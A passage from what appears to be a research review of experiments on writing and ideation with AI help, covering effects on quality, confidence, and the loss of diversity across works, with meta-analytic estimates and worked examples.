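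An experiment with twice as many students got the opposite result. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, 225 university students did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it produced more creative work with less effort, but they enjoyed the task less and saw less value in it. Wu and colleagues found something similar with office tasks. A drop in enjoyment or confidence therefore isn't by itself evidence of worse work.

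### Another person as the partner

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* (Lai, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI partner with a human one. The researchers randomly assigned people to 68 pairs of humans and 72 pairs of one human and GPT-4o. The pairs thought up unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns going first.

McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A*, a Penn State interview with two of the researchers, that human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object and human–AI pairs with about 12. The AI's ideas were also about four times as long as the humans', at 13 words compared with three. The human–AI pairs seemed more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

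Correcting for length is fair when the extra words don't improve the idea. As uses for a brick, "make red pigment" and "grind it into powder and use it as red pigment for a mural" are the same idea, so if a scoring method rates the longer version as more original, the researchers should remove the difference. But detail can also make an idea better, and in that case the correction removes part of what the AI contributed.

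*Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Min Tang and colleagues assigned 202 university students in Germany to work with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT. On three tasks that called for many unusual ideas, such as imagining a world without food, human judges rated the student pairs' answers as more original and clever than the rest. An automated scoring system gave the ChatGPT answers higher scores, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the system's bias toward long answers. The students who used ChatGPT did no better than those who used Google. The groups didn't differ on another task, which asked for a creative but useful solution to a problem.

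Lai and colleagues also measured the variety of people's own ideas separately from their partners'. People working with GPT-4o had less varied ideas than people working with another person, and the benefit of a human partner grew during the session. This is the best evidence in the experiment that an AI partner affects a person's own thinking, because the AI's ideas can't directly lower this score. Lai and colleagues suggest that people may have been less engaged with the AI. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that students credited ChatGPT with most of the creative work, and that only the student pairs ended the session more confident in their own creativity.

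### Losing to a partner or to working alone

These results don't show that people would have done better without the AI. A good human partner contributes ideas, reacts to bad ones and keeps the conversation going. If people working with GPT-4o do worse than people working with a friend, the AI may have made their work worse, or it may have helped less than the friend did. Telling these apart requires a comparison with people working alone, which neither Lai and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues made.

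Lai told McAuliffe that a human partner is a closer comparison for an AI, because both supply words and ideas for the person to work with. That comparison suits a television company considering replacing half its writers' room, but not someone writing a wedding speech late at night with nobody to ask.

The effect of a human partner, the standard AI is judged against here, also varies from person to person. In their pilot, Hemmatian and colleagues asked the students how strongly they pursue what they want, a trait psychologists call drive. Students with low drive had ideas that were less original when they worked with another student than when they read a list of ideas (an effect size of 0.64). Students with high drive did better with GPT-4 than with the list (0.53). Students who admitted leaving the thinking to their partner had ideas that were less original if the partner was human, but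 not if it was GPT-4. That runs against the worry that AI encourages people to put in less effort, although the correlation with human partners comes from only 20 people.

Not all group experiments have favoured human partners. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that mixing people and AI helped in a group game, while combining two different models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, brought only marginal gains. It attributes the benefits of mixed groups to differences in how people and AI think. Someone who already has a human partner might therefore gain from adding an AI, even if replacing the partner with one would be a mistake.

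### A weak poet

The AI in the poetry experiments was poor at poetry, at least in the eyes of the professional poets. That matters for how far the results apply to newer models. The edited poems' average lay about 65% of the way from the solo writers' average down to the AI's:

(18.23 − 12.55) / (18.23 − 9.45) ≈ 0.65

Suppose a better system wrote poems that the same judges scored at 25, and its drafts pulled the editors just as hard. The editors would then average

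18.23 + 0.65 × (25 − 18.23) ≈ 22.6

which is more than four points above the people who wrote alone. The same anchoring would now improve the work.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, came close to testing this with GPT-4.1. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In one group, each person typed an idea of up to ten words, the model rewrote it, and the person could revise the result before submitting it. People in this group behaved much as McGuire and colleagues say editors do. The researchers looked closely at 20 of them and found that 90% had simply accepted the model's version. The group also felt less ownership of their ideas than people whom the model had questioned about theirs. But four raters from the innovation department of a car manufacturer scored the group's ideas higher than those of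 people without AI (effect size 0.55).

Writing a product idea is a different task from writing a poem, and GPT-4.1 easily writes clear, workable paragraphs. But experiments with stories suggest that the model matters too. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, people seemed to lose originality when they wrote with GPT-2, a very weak partner. Raters in Li's (2026) *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* found stories by AI alone more creative than stories by people alone. McGuire and colleagues expect co-creating to work better than editing with any AI, but they acknowledge that they hadn't tested this with models such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

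A stronger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of confidence, and might make it worse. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people listed arguments for a health claim with help from GPT-4. One participant found the AI's ideas so good that it was hard to think of anything more creative. Another said that its speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process".

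### An imposed order of work

Qin and colleagues mainly studied when people should start using AI. Half their participants could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. Creative self-efficacy fell from 5.09 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale among those who started with the AI, but hardly changed among those who started alone (5.36 to 5.30). Those who started with the AI also wrote ideas that overlapped more with GPT-4's.

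This gives limited support to the advice to think first and ask the AI later. Nobody scored how good the arguments were. The group that had to write three ideas first was also guaranteed some ideas GPT-4 hadn't influenced, so the lower overlap isn't very surprising. Both groups used the AI, so the experiment can't show that either order was worse than working alone.

Thinking first can also make work less creative. *The Hidden Cost of Human-First Collaboration* (2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 741 people worked on product designs and on marketing plans for new coffee products. The tasks involved developing an idea rather than finding one. People who began alone and then used AI produced less creative work than people who began with AI. The paper's explanation is that the people who began alone felt the idea was theirs and resisted the AI's suggestions for restructuring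 it, even when those suggestions would have made it clearer. The effect was weaker among people who trusted the AI more.

McGuire and colleagues want the person to set the direction so that they believe in their own ideas. That belief may help a poet find the next line, but it can also make someone with a muddled marketing plan turn down good advice. In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed who went first and when the AI could contribute. None of the experiments on order let people work like a writer at home, who can ask for a draft, dislike it, write a page alone and come back with a question.

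## The view that AI improves single works but makes them more alike

Someone can accept that AI assistance improves individual stories and still think it is bad for fiction as a whole. Readers, publishers and companies choose among works by many people, and those works can become more alike even as each one gets better. People who hold this view usually want writers to keep using AI, but worry about what happens when nearly everyone uses the same few models.

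### A social dilemma

Doshi and Hauser compare writing with AI to a social dilemma, a situation such as overfishing in which each person does better by acting in a certain way, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Every writer who learns that readers rate AI-assisted stories higher has a reason to use the AI again. If publishers embraced these stories, the books on sale would become more alike. Doshi and Hauser call this a "downward spiral".

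Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how the range of ideas narrows. They asked for creative explanations of why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Of three people working alone, one suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, another that a huge cloud is drifting past, and the third that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from the language model Qwen3-235B all involved dark matter: a sheet of it bending the light away, a sheet of dark-matter creatures feeding on starlight, and a wave of it wrapping each star in a shell.

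Suppose raters give each human answer 5 out of 10 and each AI answer 7. Two answers differ by 0.2 if both come from the AI and by 0.8 otherwise. The three people then switch, one at a time, to handing in an AI answer.

| People using the AI | Average quality | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.2 |

Each person gains two points by switching, whatever the others do. The first switch doesn't reduce the group's diversity, the second reduces it by 0.2 and the third by 0.4. No one has a reason not to switch, because the loss of diversity doesn't lower anyone's own score.

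The ratings and distances are invented, but Nguyen and colleagues found the same general pattern in 800 answers to four such questions, and in 800 short stories. As the share of AI users rose, average quality rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply when the "users" handed in the model's text unchanged. They simulated that share by mixing assisted and unassisted works in different proportions. Participants didn't choose whether to use the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep adopting it, as the spiral requires.

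Calling this a dilemma also assumes that the lost variety harms people more than the higher quality helps them, which a similarity score can't show. Doshi and Hauser, writing with Léonard Boussioux and Kartik Hosanagar, defend that assumption in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They argue that a varied set of ideas is more likely to contain a few valuable outliers, and that an idea that looks useless at first can become a breakthrough. For instance, the Post-it Note came from a failed adhesive, and Slack came from the messaging tool of an abandoned video game.

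Outliers matter more when someone has more works to choose from. Suppose solo stories average 4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and assisted stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three stories will score about 5.7 on average if they are solo and 5.8 if they are assisted. The best of a hundred will score about 9.0 if they are solo and 7.5 if they are assisted. A teacher choosing from three stories would do slightly better with assisted ones, while a publisher choosing from a hundred would do much better with solo ones.

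The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Boussioux and four collaborators on ideas for reusing waste. Evaluators often rated ideas from one person working with AI higher in overall quality than ideas from a human crowd, but they rated the crowd's ideas as more novel. The crowd also produced most of the unusual proposals, such as interlocking bricks made of foundry dust and waste plastic. This supports the claim about outliers, although nobody tracked which ideas succeeded.

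### Two estimates of the loss

Two meta-analyses have estimated how much AI reduces diversity. Holzner and colleagues combined six results from four studies with 1,017 participants and got a Hedges' g of −0.86. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a Cohen's d of 0.334.

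The estimates have opposite signs because Holzner and colleagues measured diversity, while De Rooij and Biskjaer measured homogenisation. Expressed as changes in diversity, the estimates are −0.86 and −0.33 respectively. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger estimate means that the average assisted work is more like the others in its group than about 81% of solo works are. For the smaller estimate, the figure is about 63%.

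The difference in size is harder to explain, but much of it probably comes from how few studies Holzner and colleagues had. They searched for research up to May 2025, when hardly anyone had measured diversity. One of their six results was an outlier, and removing it shrinks the estimate to −0.66 and closes about two-fifths of the gap.

At least one of the four studies also doesn't fit the question well. It compared short stories by 59 people with stories by 60 language models, so it didn't measure how alike people's stories become when an AI helps. Unedited AI texts can be very uniform. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays did. Including a study that compares people's work with unedited AI work would tend to increase the estimated loss of diversity.

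The tasks differed too. Three of the six results came from experiments on business concepts or research proposals, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenisation when people generated ideas for a specific problem. Their own collection also covered divergent thinking, writing and visual art.

The effect also varies a lot around both averages. Holzner and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.56 across settings. If those effects follow a bell curve around −0.86, about 95% of them lie between −1.95 and +0.23. A loss of 0.33 would then be quite ordinary, and AI might even increase diversity in a few settings. De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide to the typical loss, because it rests on more studies and uses a model that allows for several results coming from the same study, but the loss in any particular setting may be quite different.

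### Where the loss is largest and how long it lasts

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four kinds of task and found the strongest effect in idea generation, where people propose solutions to a defined problem such as improving public transport. They found no strong evidence of differences among the other three: writing, visual art, and open-ended divergent thinking, such as listing uses for a paper clip. People with a specific problem to solve may rely more on the AI's predictable suggestions. There are also fewer sensible ways to improve public transport than to use a paper clip, so a few popular suggestions could displace much of the variety.

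The real-world evidence comes from comparing essays and artworks made before and after AI tools spread. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant fall in diversity in these comparisons too. They are less reliable than randomised experiments because fashions and the people who publish can change over the same years.

Some of this similarity may persist after people stop using AI. In a few of the studies, people who had stopped using it still produced more similar work on new tasks than people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students over seven days in the laboratory and tested them again 30 days later. The ChatGPT group produced more creative work than the control group on each of five days. When they worked without ChatGPT, on the seventh day and at the follow-up, their creative performance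 returned to baseline, but their work remained more alike.

The students seem to have ended up worse off, because their gains disappeared while their work was still more alike a month later. Their performance only fell back to its starting level, though, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT damaged anyone's ability. It is unclear why the similarity lasted. The students may have picked up ChatGPT's way of approaching that kind of task. With only 61 students divided between two groups, a few people with similar habits could also have affected the result.

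### Rewarding originality

Doshi and Hauser offered their writers no bonus for a good or unusual story and suggested that a later experiment might reward novelty. A person with no reason to stand out may accept the first adequate suggestion. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether giving people a reason to stand out would change this. They ran two trials and registered the design and main analyses in advance.

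Both trials had a two-by-two design. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned people to write alone or with GPT-5 mini, and to earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality. The AI was an ordinary chat assistant beside a text editor. People in the AI groups had to use it at least once but could ignore what it wrote.

In the story trial, Jo and Raghavan told the originality groups that they were competing against thousands of other entries and should stand out. Only the most original entries, at most the top quarter, earned the bonus. The quality groups imagined that they were starting a writing class and wanted an A. Everyone in those groups who met the standard earned a bonus.

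| | Story trial | Product pitch trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 400 |
| Task | A story of 250–350 words | A pitch of 100–125 words for a digital camera |
| Planning without AI | Up to 5 minutes | No separate planning stage |
| Effect of the originality reward with AI | More varied on most measures, but not significantly | Significantly more varied on 6 of 7 measures |
| Effect of the originality reward without AI | Little difference | Significantly more varied on 3 of 7 measures |

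Each of the seven measures relies on a different embedding model, because no single one is standard.

The reward recovered only part of the lost variety. Across the two trials and both kinds of reward, assisted texts were significantly more alike than solo texts in 19 of 28 comparisons. The reward may have shown no effect in the story trial only because that trial was smaller, with 50 people per group instead of 100. The difference in tasks may also matter. People can vary a story freely without a reward, but a pitch for a camera with a fixed list of features leaves them little room, so a reward may make more difference to the pitch.

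People seem to have become more original by using less of the AI's text, rather than by avoiding the AI. Jo and Raghavan measured the share of short word sequences in each final text that had first appeared in the AI's replies, leaving out any that the writer had typed in the prompt. In the pitch trial, the median share was 87% when people earned a bonus for quality and 67% when they earned it for originality, though both groups spent about the same effort on prompting. In the story trial, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, with no matching gain in variety.

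Editing also made the texts less alike, without any special reward. In the AI groups, 91% of the story writers asked for at least one complete draft. Many of the drafts had similar openings, such as "I woke up in...", and the first drafts were 43% more alike than the finished texts, on average across the embedding measures in both trials. The finished assisted stories no longer differed much from solo stories in variety of wording, but they were still more alike in content and style.

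Writers who copied little of the AI's text produced stories about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. This doesn't prove that copying less makes stories more distinctive, because writers chose how much to copy, and those with unusual ideas may have found less worth using. People with more experience of AI copied more, which suggests that practice alone won't make stories less alike.

Jo and Raghavan withheld the AI during the planning stage of the story trial to isolate its effect on drafting and style. So AI assistance can make stories more alike even when people begin with their own plans. But the trial is only a weak test of whether human planning can reduce this effect, since participants planned for five minutes at most and a complete AI draft could easily displace a rough outline.

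The texts written for the originality bonus were more varied but scored somewhat lower when GPT-6 Luna, another AI model, marked them against the quality groups' criteria. When Jo and Raghavan compared only texts with the same score, the pitches written for originality were still more varied at every score from 5 to 8 out of 8, so careless writing doesn't fully explain the difference. But no readers rated how creative or enjoyable the texts were, and a pitch can differ from the others because its flaws are unusual.

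The trials suggest that the social dilemma is weaker when writers are rewarded for being different. If a writer's income depends on standing out, similarity hurts the writer as well as the group. Competitive college admissions create a somewhat similar incentive, and a teacher could create one by grading essays partly on originality. A person writing a wedding speech has no such incentive, since the guests won't hear the other speeches the same AI helped write. The trials can't separate the effect of asking for originality from the effect of competition, because they combined the two.

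### Models that resemble one another

If people's work is more alike because they use the same AI, using different models would help only if the models' answers differed. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. A typical model did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. When Wenger and Kenett raised the randomness of the output to get more variety, the models produced nonsense.

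Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked whether this resemblance is growing. They gave 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, ten alternate-uses questions and 100 open-ended requests from real users. They grouped the models by release month into nine successive periods. Within each period, they paired models from different providers and measured the average distance in meaning between the two models' answers to the same question. They then fitted a straight line to these distances across the nine periods.

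On the alternate uses task, the distance fell by about 0.014 per period, from around 0.50 in the earliest to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real requests, it fell by only about 0.0017 per period, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend didn't depend on a few companies with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model per provider in each period, and found a downward trend every time.

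The first result is striking because the task explicitly asks for unusual answers. The second better reflects what people ask of a chatbot, and the change there is small. Neither directly measures co-creation, since no people took part. Patel and colleagues used one answer per model to each question and compared the answers with a single embedding model. They also didn't control for length, so part of the trend could come from newer models writing lists of a similar length and format.

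Patel and colleagues' data don't support their suggestion that the models are becoming less creative, because two models can both improve and still converge on the same good answer. The results matter more to people who hope to restore variety by mixing tools. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, using five models and a range of personas preserved more diversity in most settings than using one model. If the companies' models keep converging, this approach will help less.

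### Shared tools or lost creativity

De Rooij and Biskjaer describe a "reorganization" of creative diversity, in which each person's work can improve while the variety between people shrinks. They don't think their results show that AI makes people less creative. They attribute the loss of variety to how people currently use AI, since many people consult similar systems and adopt similar suggestions. *The convergence paradox* links the problem to algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same algorithm and so make similar decisions. If that is the cause, different tools or rewards should bring the variety back.

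Another reply is that people who use AI make more work. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a study of an online art platform where AI-assisted artists added more novel work in total, even though average novelty fell. Suppose an artist makes ten pictures a year, three of them novel. With AI, the artist makes twenty, four of them novel. The share of novel pictures drops from 30% to 20%, but the public gets one more novel picture. That helps only if people can find it among the sixteen ordinary ones, and the artists' novel pictures might still resemble one another.

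The incentive trials partly support the reply, because people using the same AI wrote more varied pitches when the bonus changed. But those pitches were still less varied than those people wrote alone. *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* also argues that generative models inherently tend to regress toward the mean, so their output varies less than what people produce. If so, changing the reward would help only to the extent that people depart from the AI's text.

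The students' work stayed similar after they stopped using ChatGPT. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that shared tools are the whole cause, because the effect should then have disappeared with the tool. A larger experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to use the same model, different models or no AI for several months, then having everyone work unaided. The shared tool would be the likely cause if the AI users' work became as varied as everyone else's, but if it didn't, the AI would have changed how they think, even if raters still found each person's work as creative as before.

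That experiment would not settle whether the loss of variety matters. A test of that would have readers choose from whole pools of work, for example by picking their favourite from a hundred assisted stories and another from a hundred solo ones. If they liked the assisted favourite at least as much as the solo one, the loss of variety would not have left those readers worse off. If they preferred the solo favourite, the dilemma would be real, even though the average assisted story was better.

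## How much skill, task and model explain the differences between studies

The social dilemma arises only if AI assistance improves individual works, and experiments differ widely on whether it does. The effect sizes described so far run from about −1.2, for people who edited a weak AI's poems, to 1.88, for one set of ideas produced with ChatGPT. The usual explanations are that participants differed in skill, did different tasks or used different models. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations by pooling many experiments and comparing groups of experiments within the pool.

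### The average and the spread

Holzner and colleagues screened 691 records and kept 28 studies with 8,214 participants, which gave them 127 effect sizes. Most compare an AI working alone with people. Another 21, from 12 studies with 2,798 participants, compare people who had AI help with people who didn't, and six concern the loss of diversity.

Holzner and colleagues combined the 21 results with a random-effects model, which lets each study have its own true effect and estimates both the average effect and how much the effects vary. The average was a Hedges' g of 0.27 in favour of assistance, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted work scores higher than about 61% of solo works. The average is somewhat sensitive to which studies are included. When they left out one result at a time, it moved between 0.20 and 0.34, and without certain studies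 the interval just included zero.

The variation around the average is much larger than the average itself. Holzner and colleagues report an I-squared of 94%, which means that about that share of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies, and the rest reflects chance differences in who took part. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.326, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57.

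These figures give a rough forecast for a new study. Its true effect could differ from 0.27 because settings differ (the variance of 0.326) and because the average is itself uncertain (a standard error of about 0.13, from the width of its interval):

combined spread = √(0.326 + 0.13²) ≈ 0.59

95% range = 0.27 ± 1.96 × 0.59 ≈ −0.9 to 1.4

A new study could therefore find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit. If effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.57, AI help makes work worse in about 32% of settings. In about a fifth of settings, the harm is larger than 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

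The average effect can be positive even if AI assistance makes results worse in some settings. For example, effects of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6 in three settings average 0.27, but in the third, people would have done better without the AI. The interval from 0.02 to 0.53 shows how precisely the average is known, not the range of likely effects. With ten times as many results, it would narrow to about 0.19 to 0.35, but the range of effects to expect in a new study would hardly change.

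The estimate that AI assistance does harm in about a third of settings assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, and 21 results are too few to check that. Several results also came from the same study, so they aren't fully independent. Removing one unusually large result reduces the variance to 0.227. Even if the average then fell to 0.20, the lowest found by removing one result at a time, the share of settings with harm would still be about a third. A setting is a combination of people, task, tool and judges, so the estimate doesn't mean that a third of the writers in any given experiment did worse.

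The poets' lower scores for edited poems (about −0.7 in the turn-taking experiment) and the carmaker's higher ratings for rewritten ideas (0.55) both fall well inside the range, so the poetry and ChatGPT experiments look less contradictory.

### Laypeople, product ideas and GPT-3.5

Holzner and colleagues then compared groups of results to see where AI helped most. They ran a similar analysis for AI working alone, and the two analyses are more informative together.

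| Group of results | Assisted against unassisted people (95% interval) | AI alone against people |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.65 (0.24 to 1.07) | 0.92 |
| Academics | −0.06 (−0.48 to 0.37) | −0.22 |
| Business people | −0.02 (−0.58 to 0.54) | 0.54 |
| Product ideas | 0.74 (0.13 to 1.36) | not reported |
| Creative writing | 0.05 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 (0.28 to 0.89) | not reported |
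| GPT-4 | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.40) | 0.50 |

It isn't clear whether each number in the middle column is the group's own average or its distance from the overall average of 0.27. Holzner and colleagues write that GPT-4 shows "no detectable deviation from the overall mean", which suggests distances. But they also conclude that laypeople benefit from AI and domain experts don't, which makes sense only if the numbers are averages. If the numbers are distances, academics gained about 0.21, business people 0.25 and creative writers 0.32, so AI helped every group to some degree. Elsewhere, Holzner and colleagues call the benefit robust for both laypeople and experts.

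The numbers seem more likely to be group averages than distances from the overall average. The overall figure, 0.27, lies between the highest and lowest number for each kind of group, as it should if they are averages. If they were distances, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would both be above the overall average, and the remaining models would have to pull it down. There seems to be no later version that settles the question, since the Munich Center for Machine Learning lists the paper only as a May 2025 preprint with the same headline results. Laypeople gained more than academics on either reading.

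The differences between groups are also uncertain. The gap between AI's estimated effects on product ideas and creative writing is 0.70, but if the two estimates are independent, its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 1.46. The studies could therefore have produced this gap even if AI helped equally with both tasks.

A more serious problem is that the groups overlap. In one of the pooled studies, 90 laypeople recruited online generated product ideas using GPT-3.5, so the same result counts towards all three of the groups with large gains. In two others, business people used GPT-4 and experts judged the ideas. GPT-4's figure might be low because of the model, because the participants already knew the field, or because the judges were demanding. Holzner and colleagues examined each factor separately, so their analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

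Even so, their figures put a rough ceiling on what each factor could explain. When two groups have different averages, the difference adds most to the overall variance if half the results are in each group, and it then adds a quarter of the difference squared. For laypeople and academics:

(0.65 + 0.06)² / 4 ≈ 0.126

Differences in skill could explain at most 39% of the total variance of 0.326, leaving about three-fifths unexplained. The same calculation gives at most 37% for the task (product ideas against creative writing) and 19% for the model (GPT-3.5 against GPT-4). Real splits are less even than the calculation assumes, which lowers the shares, although groups that Holzner and colleagues didn't report could raise them. The percentages can't be added together, because one study can belong to several groups.

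### Larger collections of studies

*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pools 141 effect sizes from 44 studies published over five years, and covers more studies of creative tasks than Holzner and colleagues did. The average gain from assistance is 0.54, twice the earlier estimate, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.81. Non-experts gained more than experts, as in the earlier analysis, and gains were larger in general creative domains than in specialised ones.

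The two estimates differ less than they appear to, since their intervals overlap. The larger one may also be too high, because *Uneven Gains* reports signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find a benefit are more likely to be published than those that don't. The two analyses probably include many of the same studies, so they confirm each other less strongly than two separate experiments would. The result for domains may partly repeat the result for expertise, because specialised tasks such as designing a building tend to attract people who already know how to do them, while anyone can list uses for a brick.

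The 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human-AI teams with the stronger of the person and the AI. By that measure, teams did significantly better when creating something than when making a decision, according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The researchers' explanation, reported in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), is that designing an image takes both inspiration, which people supply, and detailed execution, which AI often does well.

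This is decent evidence that teams are better suited to creation tasks than to decision tasks. It is weaker evidence about poems and stories, because the creation tasks included summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat, which judges would rarely score for originality. The teams' small lead on creation tasks may also have been due to chance.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, covering all kinds of tasks. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers, judging whether they qualified and extracting the numbers. A second AI, from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and found no wrong averages,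 standard deviations or sample sizes.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the person or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held even though the 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify or predict, and the two collections hardly overlap. On average, teams of a person and generative AI have not outperformed the better of the two working alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments allow this comparison, because the rest did not test the AI alone.

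Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of larger gains was whether the AI or the person did better alone. People gained a lot when the AI was better and little otherwise. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two performed more alike on creation tasks.

This suggests that skill, task and model may matter mainly through how much better or worse the AI is than the person when each works alone. AI has a large lead over laypeople, a weak model does worse than people at writing stories, and a better model improves the AI's position relative to everyone. Much of Holzner and colleagues' table fits this pattern. AI outperformed laypeople by 0.92, and laypeople gained the most from its help. It did worse than academics and human creative writers, and neither group gained much.

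GPT-4 outperformed people by 0.50 when it worked alone, yet people who used it gained only 0.09. Business people show a similar mismatch, though the estimate that AI outperformed them by 0.54 is so uncertain that the true gap could be zero. Participants in those studies may have been too experienced for GPT-4 to help, or they may not have used its better ideas. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants. This complicates the explanation based on skill, because many of the laypeople in creativity experiments come from the same websites.

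### Why the model's age matters

The models in these collections are old. Of Holzner and colleagues' 127 effect sizes, 37 come from tests of GPT-4 and another 25 from tests of GPT-3.5. Publication delays make this worse, because an article can appear years after its experiment. A well-known field experiment on consultants using AI, for example, circulated as a paper in 2023 and came out in a journal in 2026. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it almost inevitably excludes the most recent experiments. It used GPT-6 Astra to read the papers, a far stronger model than most of those the papers tested.

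Some articles published in 2026 still report results for GPT-3.5. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small open model on writing haiku, film synopses and very short stories. On a computed measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 in all three forms, and human writing scored higher than both.

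They also gave the divergent association task, in which people name ten unrelated nouns, to a broader set of models and compared the scores with those of 100,000 people. Several models released up to June 2025 beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people. GPT-4-turbo scored clearly lower than its predecessor, GPT-4, and more than 90% of its lists contained the word "ocean". The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how well it does a particular task.

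A stronger model also changes the two comparisons in opposite directions. Suppose a person's solo stories average 5 out of 10 and there are three AIs of increasing quality.

| AI alone | Person with the AI | Gain over the person alone | What the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 6.0 | 6.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | +3.0 | 0 |

With each new model, AI assistance looks better and the person's contribution looks worse. An experiment with the weakest AI would find that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, while one with the strongest would find that the AI does at least as well without the person. These numbers are invented, and the second column needn't rise so smoothly in reality.

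In one large experiment, the quality of AI-assisted work stayed flat as developers used more computing power to train the models, even though the models' own output steadily improved. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models, and experienced peers graded the work out of seven. Access to AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, and people finished about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models. Merali concludes that people limit what the best models can achieve because they stop once the work is good enough.

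The pay may have encouraged this. Everyone who scored 5 or more got the same bonus, so improving a 5 to a 7 earned nothing extra. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, also had clearer standards than a poem does, so a poet might keep revising after a manager would stop. Still, the table above assumes that a stronger model produces stronger assisted work, and Merali's result shows that this doesn't always happen.

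*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* found that pairs of AIs wrote more creative solutions than a single AI on two of three tasks. When a person improves an AI's first draft, a second AI may therefore be able to do the same.

### Data that would separate the three

Comparing an old experiment with a new one rarely isolates the effect of the model, since other things change too. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared English compositions by 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong. In 2022, 44 students wrote with early models such as GPT-2. After ChatGPT came out, the other 46 could choose among much stronger models, including GPT-4. The newer models seemed to raise the scores of weaker students. But the earlier group wrote creative stories and the later group wrote feature articles, so the difference could come from the genre, the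 model or the students.

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every assisted writer had the same button for getting ideas from GPT-4, and the less creative writers gained most. The topics, model and raters were the same for everyone, so this is better evidence about skill than any comparison between studies. However, it covers only one task and one model.

An experiment that separated the effects of skill, task and model would first measure each participant's skill with an unaided piece of the same kind of work, not a general creativity test. It would then randomly assign novices and experts to two or more tasks, and to no AI, an older model or a newer one. The same raters would score all the work, including pieces each model produced alone, to show whether the person had added anything. Merali's experiment already has one part of this design, because it assigned models at random and drew the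 tasks within each profession from the same set.

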